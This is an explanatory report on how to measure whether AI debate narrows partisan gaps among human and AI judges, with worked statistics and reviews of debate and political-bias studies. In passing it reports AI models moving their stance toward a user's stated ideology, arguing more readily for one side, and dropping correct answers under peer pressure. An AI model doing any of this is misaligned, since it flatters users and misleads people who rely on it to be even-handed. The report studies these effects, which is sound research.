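| Debate changes the ideology gap by 5 points | 12,500 |

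Detecting the narrowing in the worked example, from 40 points to 20, would take about 700 judges. Few debates would change a partisan gap by that much.

Asking the same judges before and after the debate reduces the number of judges needed, because it removes stable differences between people. Having each judge read several debates also helps, though ten verdicts from one person carry less information than ten verdicts from ten people. The number of debates matters too, because if every judge reads the same carbon-tax debate and Debater A happens to argue badly in it, the result applies only to that transcript.

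Carro and colleagues published a calculation of the sample size needed to detect an interaction between the protocol a judge experienced and the judge's prior belief. With five protocols and two belief groups, they needed 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" effect. By general convention, "medium" is defined relative to how much individuals vary. When yes-or-no verdicts split about evenly, a medium interaction between two protocols means that the gap between the belief groups changes by about 50 percentage points. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people, or about 50 for each combination of protocol and belief. With groups of that size, a comparison of two protocols based on final verdicts alone could reliably detect a change of about 40 points, but would often miss the 20-point changes in the worked example.

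### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposed beliefs

The closest experiment to the proposed test is by Rahman and colleagues. They recruited 68 human judges for a set of factual claims about COVID-19, some with mainstream beliefs about the disease and some with sceptical ones, and later added claims about climate change. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. The judges had to decide whether each claim was true. (The same work includes persona judges and an analysis of the debaters' persuasion strategies.)

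Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. On COVID-19, debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges. This difference of about 10 points may not mean that debate does more for one group than for the other.

The regressions do not support that reading. For consultancy, mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were 0.70 times those of sceptical judges, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.42 to 1.10. For debate, the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). Rahman and colleagues estimated the interaction, which is approximately the second ratio divided by the first, at 1.55 (0.87 to 2.74), with a p-value of 0.13. If debate made no difference to the gap, a study of this size would still produce an interaction at least this far from 1 about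 13% of the time.

They suggest cautiously that debate may equalise the two groups, but their data are also compatible with no change in the gap or a slight widening. It is also unclear whether the groups differed under consultancy, because the interval for consultancy includes 1 as well.

They also describe accuracy under debate as virtually identical in the two groups, but only the estimates are that close, and the uncertainty around them is wide. If sceptical judges were right 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.71 would put mainstream judges at 62% and one of 1.71 would put them at 80%. The experiment cannot exclude either result, so it has not shown that the groups are equal. That would require an interval narrow enough to rule out every difference that matters.

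If the interaction's true value is 1.55, the width of its interval suggests that a study would need about three and a half times as much data to detect it 80% of the time, or around 240 judges reading the same number of debates each. It would need more if the true effect is smaller, as is common when a first estimate comes from a small sample.

### Topic beliefs are not party attachment

Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, such as where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. A conservative and a liberal who trusted the vaccines would both count as mainstream on that point. Party attachment could therefore vary within each group, so even a decisive interaction in this experiment would have been about prior beliefs rather than political identity.

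They did ask whether each judge was conservative, liberal or moderate, and they controlled for the answer in one regression. Their regression for debate instead controls for whether the judge lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. They chose this variable partly by stepwise selection, in which an algorithm adds and drops variables according to how well they fit. The interaction model includes neither variable. So politics may have predicted accuracy less well than place of residence in this sample, but nobody has estimated whether debate changed the gap between liberals and conservatives.

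The COVID-19 data could support a rough version of that estimate, since the judges answered the politics question. But with so few judges, the result would almost certainly be inconclusive.

### How equal accuracy can hide partisan votes

The other difficulty is that Rahman and colleagues measured whether each verdict was correct, and two groups of judges can be equally accurate even when both vote along party lines.

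Suppose Laura, who leans left, and Robert, who leans right, judge the same ten factual claims. The correct answer favours the left on five claims and the right on the other five. Each judge is right on all five claims where the correct answer favours their own side and on two of the other five. Both are therefore 70% accurate, but Laura chooses the left's answer eight times and Robert only twice. Their accuracy gap is zero, while their ideology gap, the difference in how often they choose the left's answer, is 60 percentage points.

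To find this pattern, an experimenter has to label each possible verdict with the side it favours before collecting any data, and use that label as the outcome. For some claims, neither verdict favours a side. In one debate from the COVID-19 experiment, two AI systems argued over whether most coronaviruses are more common in winter. Judges can get that right or wrong, but it is hard to see why either side would prefer one answer. Including such claims shrinks the measured ideology gap, so an experimenter should either leave them out or use them as a comparison.

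On policy questions, a study can record only which side a judge chose. Carro and colleagues considered using subjective questions but decided against it. They reasoned that such questions can show whether debate shifts people's beliefs, but that a shift would not necessarily mean better judgment. They say these questions need different measures, such as bias and fairness, and plan a separate paper on them.

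### Little-known science and weak beliefs

For their own experiment, Carro and colleagues chose subjects at the opposite extreme from COVID-19. These were ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing, on which ordinary people would have only weak prior beliefs. None is a party issue like a carbon tax. The experiment therefore shows how debate affects disagreement when political identity has little bearing on the subject.

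Unlike in the COVID-19 experiment, the experimenters wrote a true general belief and a false one for each topic, along with specific claims consistent with each. For example, someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic flight in the 1970s. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. About half the judges began with the true general belief and half with the false one. A correct verdict therefore always fits the beliefs of the first group and conflicts with those of the second, so the difference in accuracy between the groups is also a difference in how often they chose each side.

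Each person judged one debate, in which each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and did not know what the judge believed. Debate corrected far more false beliefs than it overturned true ones. The 16-point rise in accuracy probably overstates the benefit, however, because the judges in this condition started low, at 41.3%. If that was partly due to unlucky guesses, their accuracy would probably have risen somewhat when they answered again, even without a debate. Judges in the consultancy condition started at 51.3% and ended at 48.8%, about 9 points below the debate group's final accuracy.

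In another condition, judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. If the debate had changed their general belief, the improvement should have carried over to it. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the interval ran from 49% to 67%, so they may have done little better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also compared judges who had been more and less confident before the debate. The less confident judges improved by about 4 or 5 points more, wherever the experimenters drew the line between the groups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The sample was too small to detect an interaction of this size. Such an effect would matter for political debates, where confident judges are common. If confidence limits how far people move, debate may narrow partisan gaps less on familiar issues than on mirror life, even among people with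 no partisan loyalty.

### Narrower gaps that are not improvements

The clearest examples of changing gaps come from the same experimenters' tests with AI judges. The experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief about a subject, and recorded its accuracy before and after each protocol.

| Protocol | Told the true belief | Told the false belief | Gap in points |
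|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 → 85 |
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 81 → 54 |

Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 52.3% to 50.8% with debate and from 51.5% to 48% with consultancy. Only the breakdown by group shows that debate widened the gap between the two kinds of judge while consultancy narrowed it.

Consultancy left a much smaller gap than debate here, but most of the narrowing came from judges who had been right and gave way to a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, debate narrowed the gap while making judges more accurate. Judges told the false belief went from 3.5% correct to 20.2%, those told the true belief also improved, and overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

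An experimenter can distinguish these two kinds of narrowing only because the claims have known answers. On the carbon tax, where there is no known answer, a gap that shrinks from 40 points to 20 might mean that both sides listened to good arguments or that skilful debaters talked both sides out of well-founded opinions, and the regression would return the same β₃ in either case.

These figures describe models that were told what to believe, which may have little to do with how people hold beliefs. The judges also had instructions to revise the assigned belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions. When the judges had no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically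 significant. Even the direction of debate's average effect therefore seems to depend on which model is judging.

### Trust in the AI and the choice of baseline

Consultancy is a poor baseline for measuring how debate changes the ideology gap, because a lone AI arguing for one answer also changes people's views. If the gap is smaller with debate than with consultancy, debate may have narrowed it or consultancy may have widened it. Comparing debate with consultancy, as both experiments do, can't show which happened without a group that answers the question with no AI involved.

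People's opinions of AI also affect the baseline. In most debate experiments the AI defends the right answer half the time, so judges have no reason to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues studied a more realistic case, where evaluators know the model is usually right. They worry that this knowledge alone may bias people towards accepting the model's answers. Showing evaluators arguments for both answers gave no overall advantage, although in one of their two studies it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

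Differences in how much judges trust AI could look like partisan bias in the regression. Suppose right-leaning judges trust AI less than left-leaning ones do. An AI consultant arguing for the carbon tax would then persuade more judges on the left, which would widen the gap between the two groups' verdicts. In a debate, an AI argues each side, so distrust of AI would not give either side an advantage, and the gap would be smaller. The experimenter would find a negative β₃ and might conclude that debate had reduced partisan bias, when it had only cancelled the effect of a difference in trust. Rahman and colleagues partly guard against this by controlling for judges' experience with language models. It would be better to ask judges how much they trust AI and include the interaction between their answer and the protocol in the regression.

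## Asking mirrored questions to find double standards

Mirrored questions keep the principle at stake the same but reverse which political side benefits. They help separate party loyalty from a difference in values, which comparing left-leaning and right-leaning judges on one debate can't do.

Suppose a state governor refuses to hand documents to a legislative inquiry. Debater A argues that the refusal was acceptable, and Debater B argues that it was an abuse of power. Half the judges read that the governor belongs to the left-wing party, and the other half read the same debate about a governor from the right-wing party. Judges who think governors need wide discretion should accept the refusal in either version, and judges who want strict oversight should reject it in either version, so these values shouldn't create a difference between the two versions. A group of judges that excuses its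 own side's governor more often than the other side's seems to be applying a double standard.

### Calculating the double standard

Suppose the judges accept the refusal at these rates.

| | Left-wing governor | Right-wing governor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning judges | 70% | 40% | +30 |
| Right-leaning judges | 45% | 65% | −20 |

Both groups are easier on their own governor, but by different amounts. One governor's case may really be a little easier to defend. Call that real difference d, and call the favouritism each group shows its own side b. Then:

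d + b = 30

d − b = −20

Half the difference between the two gaps gives the double standard, b = 25 points. Half their sum gives d = 5 points, a difference in the left-wing governor's favour that both groups see. With 100 judges for each of the four percentages, the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points either side of both results, so the double standard is clearly there, but the 5-point difference could be chance.

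The calculation assumes that both groups show equal favouritism. Without that assumption, 25 points is still the average of the two groups, but each group's figure depends on d. If the cases are equally strong, left-leaning judges favour their side by 30 points and right-leaning judges by 20. If the left-wing governor's case is 15 points stronger, the figures are 15 and 35. One pair of cases therefore isn't enough to tell which group is more biased.

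### Matched cases in political psychology

Political psychologists have run tests like this for decades, using studies, policies and officials' behaviour instead of AI debates. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 such experiments with 18,815 American participants. One was the 1979 experiment on capital punishment that Kahan criticised, in which supporters and opponents rated invented studies of whether it deters murder. People on both sides thought the research was better when it supported their view, even though the methods were identical and only the results differed. In another experiment, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy more when the text attributed it to their own party.

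Ditto and colleagues measure the bias as a correlation between how congenial the material was and how favourably people rated it. The average was 0.245, and the invented verdicts on the governor give about 0.25, so a double standard of 25 points would be fairly typical. Liberals averaged 0.235 and conservatives 0.255, a difference small enough to be chance. Results ranged from almost zero to 0.70. The nine unpublished experiments averaged 0.139 and the published ones 0.266, so the true average may be lower than 0.245.

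The meta-analysis left out experiments whose two versions were only loosely matched, such as those that gave each side a differently written essay. By that standard, two separately generated AI debates would not count as a mirrored pair.

### Whether mirrored cases are ever equal

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, argue that the experimenters' choices of topics and methods tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. They also argue that the experiments did not measure irrational bias, since people can reasonably judge new information partly by what they already believe.

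For instance, judges may remember past governors from the other side who hid wrongdoing. If such memories justify a 10-point shift in each group's gap, in opposite directions, then different prior beliefs account for 10 of the 25 points and the double standard for only 15.

Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, reply that they chose experiments to limit this problem. They included experiments in which participants had to evaluate specific material, such as a study's methods. They excluded those that measured only people's general opinion of the topic afterwards, because prior beliefs ought to affect a general opinion. In one of their examples, people decide whether an ambiguous mark on a ballot paper is a valid vote. Expecting their candidate to win doesn't justify accepting the mark when it favours that candidate and rejecting it when it favours the opponent.

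The logic of the ballot example is convincing, but the experiment behind it found hardly any bias. Its correlation in the meta-analysis is 0.04, though with 100 participants it could have missed a moderate effect. Two of the other examples, about dirty campaign tricks and Kahan's protest film, have correlations of 0.19 and 0.37. In both, participants could draw more on their beliefs about how each side behaves. Three experiments don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole 0.245 to motive.

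Ditto et al. also asked 401 people whether results like these demonstrate bias, and more than 90% said yes. The interpretation comes naturally, but it could still be wrong. Ditto et al. concede that trusting a party's endorsement is a sensible shortcut when a policy is unfamiliar. The 2018 paper describes a catch-22 in all such research. Experimenters have to change some information to change the motive, and the difference in information may then explain the result.

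An AI debate experiment can still use their distinction by asking judges which debater argued better and, separately, whether the governor acted acceptably. Prior beliefs about governors do less to justify a partisan gap on the first question than on the second.

Before swapping a detail, experimenters can also ask people whether it should matter. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, asked 238 students which facts about a victim should affect whether it is acceptable to harm that person for a greater good. Most said race (87%) and nationality (87%) were irrelevant, and their answers did not vary reliably with their politics.

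Other participants read about someone throwing a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Liberals were more willing to justify this when the victim was called Chip Ellsworth III than when he was called Tyrone Payton, while more conservative participants treated the two alike. The scenario also changed the apparent race of the people saved, but a lifeboat scenario that changed only the victim gave the same result. When asked about the unintended killing of civilians in war, conservatives were more accepting if the dead were Iraqi than if they were American, and liberals showed no significant difference. Each side's double standard appeared on a different issue, so a debate study that used only one issue might miss the other side's double standard.

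### Telling judges to consider the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a way to reduce this kind of bias. One experiment examined how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite possibility and gave others materials that made it more noticeable. Both methods corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

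An experimenter could tell a random half of the judges in an AI debate to ask themselves whether they would reach the same verdict if the governor came from the other party. If these judges showed a smaller double standard, the original verdicts probably weren't what judges would decide on reflection. But the change would not prove that political identity had caused the bias, since the method also worked on impressions of personality. An opposing debater may already have some of the same effect by presenting the other case. If so, judges should show smaller double standards after a debate than after a consultancy on the same governor.

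### Mirrored wording and language models

An experimenter can put mirrored questions to a language model thousands of times. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others began from different premises. For example, one question about immigration mentioned pressure on public services, and its counterpart mentioned economic growth.

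The models' stances shifted in the direction the wording favoured, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale between the two sets of terms and 1.14 points between the two sets of premises. These shifts are nearly a fifth and more than a quarter of the scale's four-point range. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

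The result for terms is easier to interpret because the paired premises make different claims. A model could reasonably agree that immigration both strains public services and helps the economy, but the multiple-choice scoring would count those two answers as a shift in stance.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this pattern ideological mimicry, meaning that a model favours whichever side the question's wording suggests. A partisan judge would favour the same side however the question was worded. When users stated their ideology, the models also moved towards it. These findings concern the stances models express when answering alone. An AI judge in a debate would read both sides' preferred terms, whose effects might cancel out, or the question's wording might favour the debater whose vocabulary it used.

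Models may also argue better for one side than the other. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models identical requests about paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, and an AI judge scored how symmetrical the rhetoric was in each pair of answers. Leading models scored between 25% and 47%, where 100% would mean the judge found no bias in any pair. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length but declined to make a parallel attack on Islam.

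Some of this asymmetry may be justified, because socialism and capitalism have different histories and a fair critic would not write the same essay about both. Scores also depend on what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic tests its models with a similar method called Paired Prompts, and Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phan and colleagues say that test resembles their separate measure of whether a model gives both sides substantive help, on which leading models scored 64% to 88%. A debater can be equally willing to argue for either governor and still argue better for one of them.

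### Building a mirrored AI debate

The safest mirrored pair starts from a single transcript. Two AI systems argue about the governor without mentioning a party, and the experimenter then makes two versions that differ only in the governor's party. (Changing only a debater's party label, and not who benefits from the verdict, tests identity cues.) The governor should be fictional, because judges know things about real politicians that no swap can equalise. The text should also state any facts that judges might otherwise supply from memory, such as what the documents contained and whether earlier governors had refused similar requests.

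Even a one-word swap can leave the versions unequal. If the documents are about deportations, judges will probably assume that a left-wing governor and a right-wing governor have different motives for withholding them. Documents about a road contract avoid this problem, but judges may then care less about which party wins. To use a charged subject, the experimenter has to mirror the policy as well, perhaps by having the left-wing governor withhold documents about a climate programme and the right-wing governor withhold documents about border security. The two debates will then contain different arguments, so the experimenter needs to check that the arguments are equally strong.

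A separate group of raters can do this with the party names hidden. The group should include equal numbers from each party, since raters from one side would bring their own double standard to the check. The raters should also guess each governor's party, because hiding the name achieves little if the policy reveals the party. The experimenter should match the two versions for length and amount of evidence, and replace contested terms with neutral ones.

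A non-significant difference between the ratings doesn't show that the versions are equal. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. For yes-or-no ratings and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, that takes about 1,700 ratings of each version, even if the two are exactly equal. Using many pairs of cases also helps, as long as the left-wing governor has the slightly stronger case in some and the right-wing governor in others.

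### Why each judge should see only one version

Showing both versions to every judge would need fewer people and could reveal double standards in individuals. But a judge who has just excused one governor will probably guess why they are being asked about the other. In *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020), Stark et al. describe an American experiment from 1948 in which 37% of people would let Communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first considered whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. Surveys of 25,640 people in 12 countries suggest that this pull towards even-handedness still occurs when the conditions for it are met.

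Uhlmann and colleagues showed participants both versions of a moral scenario. Liberals' first judgments were biased, and their second judgments were consistent with the first.

If every judge repeated their first verdict for the second governor, the double standard would disappear when the two orders are averaged. Left-leaning judges who read about the left-wing governor first would accept both refusals 70% of the time, and those who read about the right-wing governor first would accept both 40% of the time. The average would be 55% for each governor. Their first verdicts alone would still show the original 30-point gap.

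An experimenter who wants both verdicts from each judge should therefore randomise the order, place other debates between the two versions, and calculate the double standard from first verdicts only. The second verdicts can then show how much judges adjust after seeing both cases. The adjustment isn't necessarily an improvement, because a judge who excuses one governor out of loyalty may excuse the other to be consistent, making both verdicts too lenient.

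An AI judge that keeps no memory between conversations avoids part of this difficulty, because its verdict on one version can't affect its verdict on the other. However, it may recognise even a single version as a test of political bias and answer more carefully than it otherwise would.

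## Removing identity cues from a debate and judging it again

Unlike mirrored questions, which change who benefits from a verdict, cue stripping keeps the question the same and removes identity cues, such as party names, from the debate. If left-leaning and right-leaning judges disagree less about the stripped transcript than about the original, the cues caused part of the disagreement. The evidence on this comes from survey experiments in which people read about policies and from studies of language models, not from partisans judging AI debates.

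### How to strip a transcript

The experimenter takes a finished debate, such as the one on the carbon tax, and marks every identity cue in it. Party names and politicians' endorsements are easy to find, while slogans and loaded terms take more judgment. Suppose Debater A wrote, "Progressives have fought for years to make Big Oil pay, and a carbon tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions." A stripped version might keep both reasons but drop "Progressives" and "Big Oil": "A carbon tax makes oil companies pay for the damage they cause, and it is the cheapest way to cut emissions."

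Rewriting can accidentally weaken an argument. To guard against this, the experimenter can list every claim and reason in the original and ask people who did not do the editing to look for each one in the new version. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on messages from real debates that had been reworded for another purpose. Annotators judged that 93 of 100 reworded messages kept the original position, argument and supporting information.

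A random half of each political group then judges the original, and the other half judges the stripped version. If there are enough judges, it is worth adding a third version that is reworded as heavily as the stripped one but keeps the cues, to test whether editing alone changes verdicts.

A tester can also start from a debate without cues and add a line about where each party stands, which keeps the wording of the arguments identical. Most of the research on people works this way.

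### A gap that falls from 40 points to 28

Suppose 70% of left-leaning judges and 30% of right-leaning judges side with the tax after reading the original, compared with 64% and 36% after reading the stripped version. The ideology gap has fallen from 40 points to 28. A study would need roughly 1,900 judges, each giving one verdict, to detect a fall of that size 80% of the time.

The experimenter assigned the versions at random, so the 12 points measure an effect of the editing, apart from chance. Each group moved by 6 points, which means the cues changed the verdicts of at least 6 in every 100 judges. The true number could be higher, since some judges may dislike their own party's slogans and move the other way. The 12 points do not mean that 12% of judges voted out of loyalty.

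The 12 points are not necessarily driven by identity, since a party's endorsement can be a reasonable guide to an unfamiliar policy. Removing the endorsement takes away information as well as an appeal to loyalty.

The remaining 28 points are no easier to interpret. They include differences in values and prior beliefs, but they may also include party loyalty that the editing couldn't remove, since Laura already knew which party supports a carbon tax.

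### Leakage

Leakage occurs when readers of the stripped version work out from its content which side is which. Researchers can measure this by giving the stripped transcript to people who have not judged the debate and asking them to guess which party each position belongs to. With two parties, random guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose 80% of readers correctly guess the party from the stripped debate. If those who can't tell are right half the time, then 60% can tell and 40% are guessing, so most judges still had the cue. If an inferred party influences judges as strongly as a named one, the whole 12-point fall in the gap came from the 40% who lost the cue, and removing it for everyone would have cut the gap by 30 points (12 divided by 0.4). If an inferred party has no influence, removing the cue for everyone would have cut the gap by the same 12 points. The true figure is probably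 between 12 and 30, because many judges who could guess the party if asked won't think about it unprompted.

Another group should guess which party supports the policy from the question alone. If 78% can name the party that supports a carbon tax without seeing any debate, a leakage figure of 80% mostly reflects the topic, and further editing would be wasted effort. A less familiar policy would make a better test.

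Political reasons alone can reveal a speaker's orientation. For their controlled experiments, Elbouanani and colleagues generated arguments from five political orientations, ranging from radical left to radical right. Annotators identified the intended orientation in 92% of 100 arguments. The annotators belonged to the research team, so ordinary readers might do worse, but even a much lower figure would be far above the 20% expected from random guessing.

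### Over-stripping

An editor trying to prevent leakage may delete reasons as well as identity cues. Suppose Debater B argues that a carbon tax gives the national government too much control over how people live. This may look like a party slogan and also be the reason Robert opposes the tax. If the editor removes it, Robert has less reason to vote against the tax, and the gap shrinks because the debate no longer includes something he values.

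Elbouanani and colleagues give an example in which a left-wing and a right-wing speaker both oppose a tax increase, the first because of the burden on workers and the second because of state overreach. Hiding which speaker is which would require removing their reasons. Reducing leakage therefore risks over-stripping, and on some issues no version of the debate will avoid both.

Before any editing, people from each party should mark the reasons in the transcript that matter most to them, and the editor should keep those reasons. The experimenter can also remove cues in stages, cutting only party names and endorsements for one group of judges and also cutting loaded terms for another. If verdicts track political identity less closely once the names and endorsements are removed, that is much better evidence of a cue effect than a drop that appears only after heavy rewriting.

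### Party labels in Cohen's welfare experiments

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) provides the best-known evidence that party labels can outweigh content. Strongly partisan American students read an invented news report about a state welfare proposal. The proposal was either more generous than any existing programme, paying almost $800 a month to a family with one child, or harsher than any existing programme, paying $250. The report stated either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse.

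On a seven-point scale, liberals' support averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the proposal and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives' support averaged 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. The proposal's generosity had no detectable effect on which political group preferred it.

In another experiment, some reports named no party. Liberals who read these preferred the generous policy, and a small group of conservatives preferred the harsh one. Combining the two experiments gives a rough idea of what removing identity cues would do when each party takes its expected side.

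| Report | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous policy, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 | 2.84 |
| Generous policy, no party named | 4.75 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Harsh policy, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 | 2.31 |
| Harsh policy, no party named | 3.31 | 4.57 | 1.26 |

Without the labels, both gaps are about 45% smaller. This estimate is rough because it compares separate experiments and only 13 conservatives read the reports without labels. The experiment with labels was also small, with about nine students in each of its eight groups.

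The labelled reports also quoted politicians, such as a Democrat who said the policy would "lighten the financial burden of the poor". Removing the party information therefore also removed arguments, which is over-stripping. Cohen addressed this in a follow-up that gave 29 liberals the generous policy, either alone or with the percentages but no quotations. Learning that Democrats opposed the policy lowered support from 5.20 to 4.07, compared with a drop from 4.75 to 3.20 when the quotations were included. The label therefore had a substantial effect by itself.

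The last experiment suggests how labels work. Liberal students read about a job training programme, and some also learned that Democrats opposed it. Of those who saw no party position, 76% wrote an editorial in favour, while 71% of those who knew of the opposition wrote one against. Both groups remembered about as many details, but they imagined different programmes. Students who knew that Democrats opposed it were more likely to mention features such as menial work or low pay, and less likely to mention good wages or effective training. (They also denied that their party had influenced them, a problem for tests that rely on stated reasons.)

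An AI debate can fill some of those gaps. If the transcript states what the jobs pay, a judge doesn't need to infer it from the party label. The label should then lose some of its influence even if it isn't removed.

### Labels and arguments can both count

Later research suggests that party labels do not stop people from responding to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some American partisans also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position. This changed their attitudes, often more than the message did, but the message was equally persuasive whether or not they knew the leader's position. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand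 (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which held up under further checks.

Right-leaning judges' support for the tax was 30% with the identity cues and 36% without them. Knowing their party's position may have lowered their support by 6 points whatever the arguments, or it may have made them dismiss the arguments for the tax. The stripping test cannot distinguish these explanations with only two versions of a debate. The experimenter also needs two groups who answer the question without reading a debate, one told the parties' positions and one not. If knowing the positions lowers support by 6 points there too, it is acting as a consideration separate from the arguments. If it lowers support by less, it may also be making the debate less persuasive.

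For AI debate, a separate effect would be the less worrying result. Party labels would bias the verdict, but better arguments would still improve a debater's chances with both groups.

The amount of policy detail may also matter. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder about politics did not measurably reduce the influence of party. Debate transcripts usually contain plenty of policy detail, so party labels may matter less there than in a short survey question. But Cohen's students had details as specific as the monthly payment and still followed their party.

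### Source labels and AI judges

Language models also judge a statement differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, asked four models to evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. They presented the same statements with no source, or attributed them to another language model or to a person of a stated nationality. Without a source, the four models largely agreed with one another. Naming a source reduced that agreement, and all four models agreed less with a statement when they were told a Chinese person had written it. The drop was particularly large for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner.

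Because the wording stayed the same, neither leakage nor over-stripping can explain the change. However, the identity cue was a nationality rather than a party, and the task was to rate a single statement rather than choose between two debaters.

News sources can also act as political cues. Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that language models consistently favoured left-leaning outlets when choosing which articles to cite on politically sensitive queries. If a debater cites a newspaper, an editor may therefore need to replace its name with "a national newspaper". But this also hides how reliable the newspaper is, which a judge has good reason to want to know.

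Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed labels from debates between models, although the identities in question were not political. Several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, with no separate judge. The usual prompt tells each copy which answer is its own and which comes from a peer. Choi and colleagues measured how often a copy that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer, and subtracted how often it kept its own. In their model, that difference is

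[(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief

Removing the labels should make the two weights equal, leaving only the difference in belief. The effect of identity is then the labelled result minus the unlabelled one, as in the stripping test (40 − 28).

On questions about professional medicine with identity labels, copies of Qwen-32B switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept their own 19.2% of the time, a difference of 0.608. Without labels, the difference was 0.024. Copies also abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often without labels, while useful corrections fell by only 14.9%. Choi and colleagues could verify that removing labels did more good than harm because these questions had known answers. That check isn't possible in a carbon-tax experiment, where there is no known answer.

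Their theory predicts a difference of about zero without labels, because copies of one model have no reason, on average, to favour a peer's answer over their own. Laura and Robert are not copies, so the theory makes no equivalent prediction for the gap between them. Even for the copies, the results were sometimes far from zero. On the same medical questions, removing the labels moved Llama-8B from 0.151 to −0.157, so its copies went from favouring their peers to favouring themselves by about as much.

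### Models' responses to left-wing and right-wing speakers

Elbouanani and colleagues studied whether models respond differently to speakers from different parts of the political spectrum. They rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org, a website where people debated a question and readers voted for a winner. A language model first gave its own view on the question, then either talked with one of the debaters or read both debaters' original messages in order. For the conversations, the researchers reworded the debater's later messages to address the model. Other models recorded whether it accepted or endorsed each speaker's argument, which the researchers call adoption. They tested four open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, all well behind the current leaders.

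They also ran nearly 150,000 controlled conversations in which language models played the speakers. In the version that gave speakers the most freedom, each had a political profile and chose which side to defend.

| Speaker | Adoption, real debater alone | Model's preferred side, both real debaters present | Adoption, simulated speaker choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 37.3% | 52.2% | 70.9% |
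| Left | 39.0% | 61.3% | 81.9% |
| Right | 15.5% | 32.7% | 37.4% |
| Radical right | 3.3% | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The middle column is the closest to an AI judge reading a debate. The pattern persisted there even though an opponent's presence should have weakened it if the models were merely agreeing with whoever was talking to them. The models preferred the debater who had won the readers' vote only 56.9% of the time. These figures do not show that the models treated equally good arguments differently, because left-wing debaters may have argued better or chosen easier topics.

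The simulated speakers help with that problem, but left-wing speakers who choose their own side will usually pick one the models already favour. Another set of conversations therefore made speakers of every orientation defend both sides of each of 62 propositions. The models adopted 68.4% of arguments for progressive positions and 26.7% of those for conservative ones. The speaker's politics still mattered when the position was the same. The models adopted 37.0% of arguments for conservative positions when the speaker was left-wing and 10.8% when the speaker was radical-right. Overall, after statistical adjustment, adoption was 13.6 percentage points higher for left-wing than for right-wing speakers. The gap was 36.5 points when speakers chose their own side, so much of that larger gap probably came from the positions they defended.

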